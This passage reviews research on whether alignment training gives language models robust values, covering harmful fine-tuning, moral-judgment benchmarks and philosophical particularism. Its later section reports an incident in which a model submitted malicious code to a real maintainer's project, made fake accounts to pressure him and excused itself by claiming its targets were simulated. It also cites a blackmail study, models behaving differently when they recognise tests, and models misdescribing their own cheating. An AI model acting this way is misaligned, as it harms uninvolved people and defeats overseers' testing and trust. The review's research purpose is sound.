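Harmful training is a more demanding test. Jagadeesh and colleagues had found that training one model on bad medical advice harmed it well beyond medicine. When they gave the same training to the model they had rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and fairness, the harm was mostly confined to medicine. This model's scores on the three general tests of alignment fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the other model. It still learned to give bad medical advice, and its scores on the two health tests fell by an average of 0.26, not much less than the other model's 0.33.

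This experiment lacks an important control, a model that received the same amount of standard reinforcement learning. The researchers used such a model elsewhere in the paper, but here the model that lost more hadn't been through reinforcement learning at all. The result could therefore mean that rewarding good traits protects a model, or that any long period of reinforcement learning makes its behaviour harder to change. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

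A test with hostile instructions did include the right control. When the models were told to act as a careless medical adviser, the standard model's average score on five health tests dropped from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's dropped from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to be especially careful helped both models about equally. Rewarding good traits therefore seems to make a model more resistant to harmful prompts. This result doesn't make up for the missing control in the other experiment, because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters.

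Good examples in pretraining may give post-training a better starting point without making a model's values harder to remove. *Alignment Pretraining* trained its models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one with the best record beforehand.

Even extensive training in good character may not hold when later rewards oppose it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model to follow a constitution, then rewarded it for breaking the constitution's rules. The model still learned to break them, whether or not the constitution had given reasons for the rules. Giving reasons seemed to help a great deal in Anthropic's experiments, but the later training there rewarded good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods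 would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

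## Whether good values are enough to judge an unfamiliar case

Fine-tuning could give a model lasting concern for others and still leave it bad at handling rare moral situations. Suppose a dealer asks a caring, honest model for the cheapest way to ship live horseshoe crabs. The model first has to notice that the crabs' welfare is at stake, although the dealer hasn't mentioned it, and then weigh their welfare against the dealer's costs. It also has to act on its conclusion, for example by recommending a gentler method, or by choosing one if it is booking the shipment itself.

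A model probably has the most trouble noticing a value at stake when people seldom discuss it, and the most trouble weighing familiar values when they conflict in an unfamiliar way. In an unfamiliar setting like the inbox, it may reach the right verdict and then not act on it. Good values help with noticing, weighing and acting, but they don't supply the obscure facts needed for good advice about crabs.

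### Noticing what matters

Most moral tests don't require the model to notice what matters morally. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the writer of a typical test case leaves out irrelevant details, uses loaded words such as "steal" and "lie", and ends with a question that makes the dilemma obvious. Real emails and shipping enquiries are not simplified or labelled in this way.

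Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, judging how important each is, explaining why it matters, combining these reasons into an overall judgment, and recognising what further information would help. In their first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 short cases from earlier research. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each ability. No model did significantly worse than the public on any ability, and four models did better at identifying relevant features.

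The second experiment used 12 new cases adapted from unpublished stories. The cases avoided loaded language and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models did worse than the public at identifying relevant features. The table shows the chance, calculated from the study's estimates, that a rater would prefer the model's answer to the public's on this ability. A dash means no significant difference.

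| Model | Ready-made cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than the public at judging how important each feature was. No model differed significantly from the public in explaining why features mattered or in reaching an overall judgment. The models therefore seem to have been weakest at deciding what to reason about.

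The differences are fairly small, though, and the comparison disadvantaged the models, because the researchers picked the best of several answers from the public for each case but used the first answer from each model. Professional philosophers, who joined the second experiment, did no better than the public on any ability. Perhaps philosophers aren't better at this, or perhaps ordinary raters don't recognise the skill. Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the raters.

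The cause of the reversal is also unclear. The second set of cases was new as well as cluttered, so the models may have done well on the first set partly because those cases were in their training data. GPT-4o helped rewrite the new cases, which might have given it an advantage over the other models.

The new cases were mostly about everyday relationships, so the situations were probably not rare in pretraining text. If models have trouble finding the relevant features in these cases, they may have even more trouble in cases about horseshoe crabs, but the experiment didn't test this. It also didn't compare any model before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may have improved the models' ability to notice what matters, but not enough, or it may not have affected it at all.

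### A more favourable reading

Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, has since argued that some pessimistic findings about models' moral reasoning are overstated. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reanalyses MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote criteria that a good moral analysis should meet. Strong models had scored only about 60–75% on free-form analyses. Zhu and Lazar point out that these scores compare two different tasks, since the philosophers were trying to list everything relevant and the models were trying to write a sensible answer.

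Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write lists of criteria too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84–89% of what was in the philosophers' lists. So these models can identify many considerations that they leave out of an ordinary answer. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own standards. After they had models rewrite those criteria, the average score for the free-form analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

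This is good evidence that the original scores were too low. It is weaker evidence that the models are good at noticing what matters, because a long list can cover most of it without showing which items matter most. A version of Llama with only 3 billion parameters covered 81% of the philosophers' content, almost as much as the leading models. Zhu and Lazar take such results to mean that even small models have enough moral knowledge. The test may instead be too easy to distinguish good moral judgment from a habit of listing everything.

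Some criteria appeared on only one side's list. In the 100 dilemmas where philosophers seemed to have the most to add, the models still contributed more than twice as many of these as the philosophers did. But about 45% of the models' additions concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly. The philosophers more often raised specific consequences, such as effects on someone's career or on an institution. The models weren't uniformly more generic, since they raised deception and dignity far more often. Still, a model facing a rare situation needs to work out that situation's particular consequences, and advice to consider both sides won't help much with that.

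Zhu and Lazar dispute the pessimistic reading of MoReBench for models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but they don't overturn the reversal that Kilov and colleagues found, because they didn't rerun that experiment and MoReBench's dilemmas are carefully written. They accept that a model could do well on these dilemmas and still fail in messier settings where it has to work out for itself what matters. They also cite work by Shaw and colleagues, in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgments by more than 30% even when the right answer was fairly clear. The models that had trouble noticing what matters date from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a repeat with current models.

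### Weighing the same case consistently

A model that weighs considerations well should change its decision when the stakes change, but not when only the wording does. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans tested nine models for this in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), using three workplace situations that each had two defensible options. In one, a technical-support agent has to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who turned it down earlier because of the cost. The researchers paraphrased each situation five ways, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran every combination 100 times.

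The models mostly responded sensibly to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost very little and 2% of the time when it would take half the customer's pension. But for eight of the nine models, paraphrasing alone changed how often the model chose an option by more than 50 percentage points in at least one situation. The largest change was 99 points.

These are the most extreme results for each model, and a model that finds two defensible options about equally good could choose either without making a moral mistake. That doesn't excuse inconsistency about insider trading, which is illegal. Libert and colleagues report that paraphrasing one insider trading scenario changed how often a model broke the law by up to 88.7 points. They also cite a blackmail study by Lynch and colleagues, in which calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name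 mattered more than removing the conflict between its goal and the company's. If the description of a rare situation can change a model's behavior this much, a developer who tests one description learns little about how the model will respond to others.

One of the three situations shows how a model can apply a good value badly. A customer asks a financial company's agent how the company uses customers' data. The agent can answer directly or link to the privacy policy, which the company prefers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered directly, which is a reasonable choice. The researchers then changed the situation so that the company's legal team had found errors in the agent's internal documents and the customer preferred to read the policy online. In some of these runs, the model still disclosed the details. It valued openness but did not recognise that the usual reasons for it no longer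 applied.

### Reasoning and imitation

A model that gives consistently good verdicts might only be imitating moral reasoning. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature in 2026, Haas and colleagues distinguish *moral performance* (producing acceptable answers) from *moral competence* (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). They call the difficulty of telling these apart the *facsimile problem*. As Libert and colleagues summarise it, a model may copy the surface form of moral reasoning without stable commitments.

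The distinction matters most in rare situations. Suppose one model declines to threaten the engineer because the threat would be coercive, and another declines because the scene resembles examples in which the AI declined. They behave identically in the inbox case. But if the engineer's secret were a safety violation that could injure people, the first model could consider whether reporting it would count as coercion, while the second would copy whatever the AI did in the most similar example.

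Haas and colleagues call for adversarial tests to tell such models apart. These tests are designed to make an imitator fail. The altered transfusion case is one example, since a model that repeats the familiar answer overrides parents who have already consented. According to Libert and colleagues, Haas and colleagues' standard for competence requires both stable commitments and the ability to recognise when to defer. A test would then need some changes that should not affect the answer, like the paraphrases, and others that should reverse it, like the message from the legal team.

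No set of test cases can prove that a model answers for the right reasons, because it might have learned enough examples to pass them all. But that explanation becomes less plausible as the cases get further from its training data. A rare situation is therefore a better test of competence than a common one, provided the researcher knows what a good answer looks like.

### Does alignment training teach only the language of morality?

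In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that alignment training mostly teaches models to sound morally mature, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Other models then sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason about punishment and self-interest, those in the middle about social expectations and rules, and those at the highest about abstract principles.

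The models' answers fell into the top two stages 86% of the time, compared with roughly 20% for people. This was true of both small and large models, and asking a model to reason step by step or answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Some models also used high-stage language to justify choices that the researchers associated with lower stages.

The study shows that models talk about these dilemmas in a principled way, but it doesn't support the claim about where they learned to do so. The researchers compared only finished models, so they have no measurement from before alignment training. When they grouped the models by type of training (general, coding or reasoning), the type had no significant effect on the stage. They found a sparser moral vocabulary in a coding model, but that model could differ from the others in many ways. Kasat and colleagues call their inference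 correlational.

Pretraining could explain the pattern at least as well. The man who considers stealing a drug is Kohlberg's best-known example, and textbooks have discussed it for decades, often along with his stages. A model could learn from those discussions what a highly rated answer looks like. A better experiment would test several pretrained models and their fine-tuned versions on dilemmas that are new to them, then check whether fine-tuning changed the models' stated reasoning, their choices, or both.

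The mismatch between reasons and choices is also hard to interpret. In Kohlberg's theory, the stage depends on a person's reasons, and people at the same stage can disagree about whether the man should steal the drug, so it isn't clear what makes a choice "low-stage". It also isn't suspicious in itself that models reason at the same stage about different dilemmas, since someone with firm principles might do that too. The study gives good reason not to treat eloquent moral explanations as proof of competence, but it is weak evidence that fine-tuning only teaches models to produce such explanations.

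### Acting on the verdict

A cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute showed a clearer gap between words and conduct. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The attack failed and did no real-world harm.

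The conditions were unusually permissive. The model's task was to retrieve protected information from a simulated network, so some hacking was legitimate. AISI gave its agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters because it wanted to find out what models could do. Those filters might have stopped the attack, but they probably wouldn't have changed what the model was inclined to do.

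*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. During the attacks, it often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but these problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

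One explanation is that asking the model about harm pointed out the moral issue, so the model didn't have to notice it unaided. The ready-made cases in the first experiment by Kilov and colleagues did the same. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, an Italian news report on the investigation, adds that the model almost never considered the harm its actions might cause while it was attacking. Perhaps it could answer the moral question when asked but didn't raise it during a technical task.

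Overlooking the person can't be the whole explanation, because according to Punto Informatico the rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. It seems more likely that the model gave too much weight to finishing the task, and used its belief that it was in a simulation partly as an excuse. Either way, teaching the model that attacking strangers is wrong wouldn't have solved the problem, because it already said so.

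This case involved a familiar value in an unfamiliar setting. Nearly everyone condemns attacks on innocent people, but people have written little about what an agent should do when an authorised hacking exercise leads it to a stranger's project. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on advice about users' dilemmas greatly reduced its misconduct as an agent, but a model that judges well in conversation evidently won't always behave well in a long task. The investigation doesn't show which part of Mythos 5's training was responsible.

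Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising tests. Newer models also aren't always safer. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

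Models can also misjudge their own conduct when someone asks about it. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat in cybersecurity tests, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have believed it was allowed. Even when a model's stated verdict is right, the model may not act on it.

### Can principles settle new cases?

All of this assumes that a rare situation has features whose moral importance a model could have learned about elsewhere. *Particularists*, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, doubt that this learning always carries over, because they deny that general principles settle new cases. Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) defends the view that a feature can count in favour of an action in one situation and against it, or not matter at all, in another. In one of his examples, someone who has borrowed a book from a friend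 normally has a reason to return it, but that reason disappears if the friend turns out to have stolen the book from a library.

*Generalists* reply that principles do guide judgment in new cases. The book example might only show that "return what you borrow" is a crude version of a better principle about returning things to their rightful owners. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross offered a more modest generalism, in which considerations such as keeping promises and not harming people always count, but no formula determines which should take priority when they conflict. A model that learned Ross's principles perfectly could check a rare situation for these considerations but would still have to weigh them against each other.

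Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith make another generalist argument in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They argue that people learn to use moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which nobody could do if right actions had no pattern in common. A particularist can answer that the pattern exists but is too complicated to write down as a principle. That answer is reasonable for language models, which learn many patterns that nobody can state.

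The dispute affects how much the coverage of fine-tuning data should matter. If cruelty always counts against an action, a model can learn this from cases about dogs and apply it to crabs, once it knows that crabs can suffer. If a feature's importance can depend on the rest of the situation, good judgment in common cases is a less reliable sign of good judgment in rare ones, and a developer would need examples from a much wider range of situations.

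Generalism therefore fits training on written principles better. A particularist would worry that a model trained on a principle will apply it where it no longer serves its purpose, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with openness in the financial company. The natural remedy would be to train on pairs of similar cases in which a small change alters how much a consideration matters, such as borrowing a book from its owner and borrowing it from a thief. Generalists could welcome such pairs too, because the pairs would help a model learn when one principle outweighs another.

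The training experiments don't settle whether good values are enough to judge an unfamiliar case. Claude Sonnet 4 improved much more when the training examples explained their ethical reasons, but those explanations discussed particular cases as well as general values. In the experiments on risk aversion, adding worked examples to a constitution usually made the results worse. This counts slightly against particularism, but the comparison with morality is limited because a precise attitude to risk follows from a formula, and particularists deny that morality does.

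Claude's constitution combines the two approaches by relying on judgment and including a few absolute prohibitions. The philosopher Brad Hooker has objected to particularism because people need to know what to expect from one another, and the same concern applies to an AI system that millions of people use. A particularist could still accept absolute prohibitions as a precaution against a model's bad judgment, without believing they give the right answer in every case.
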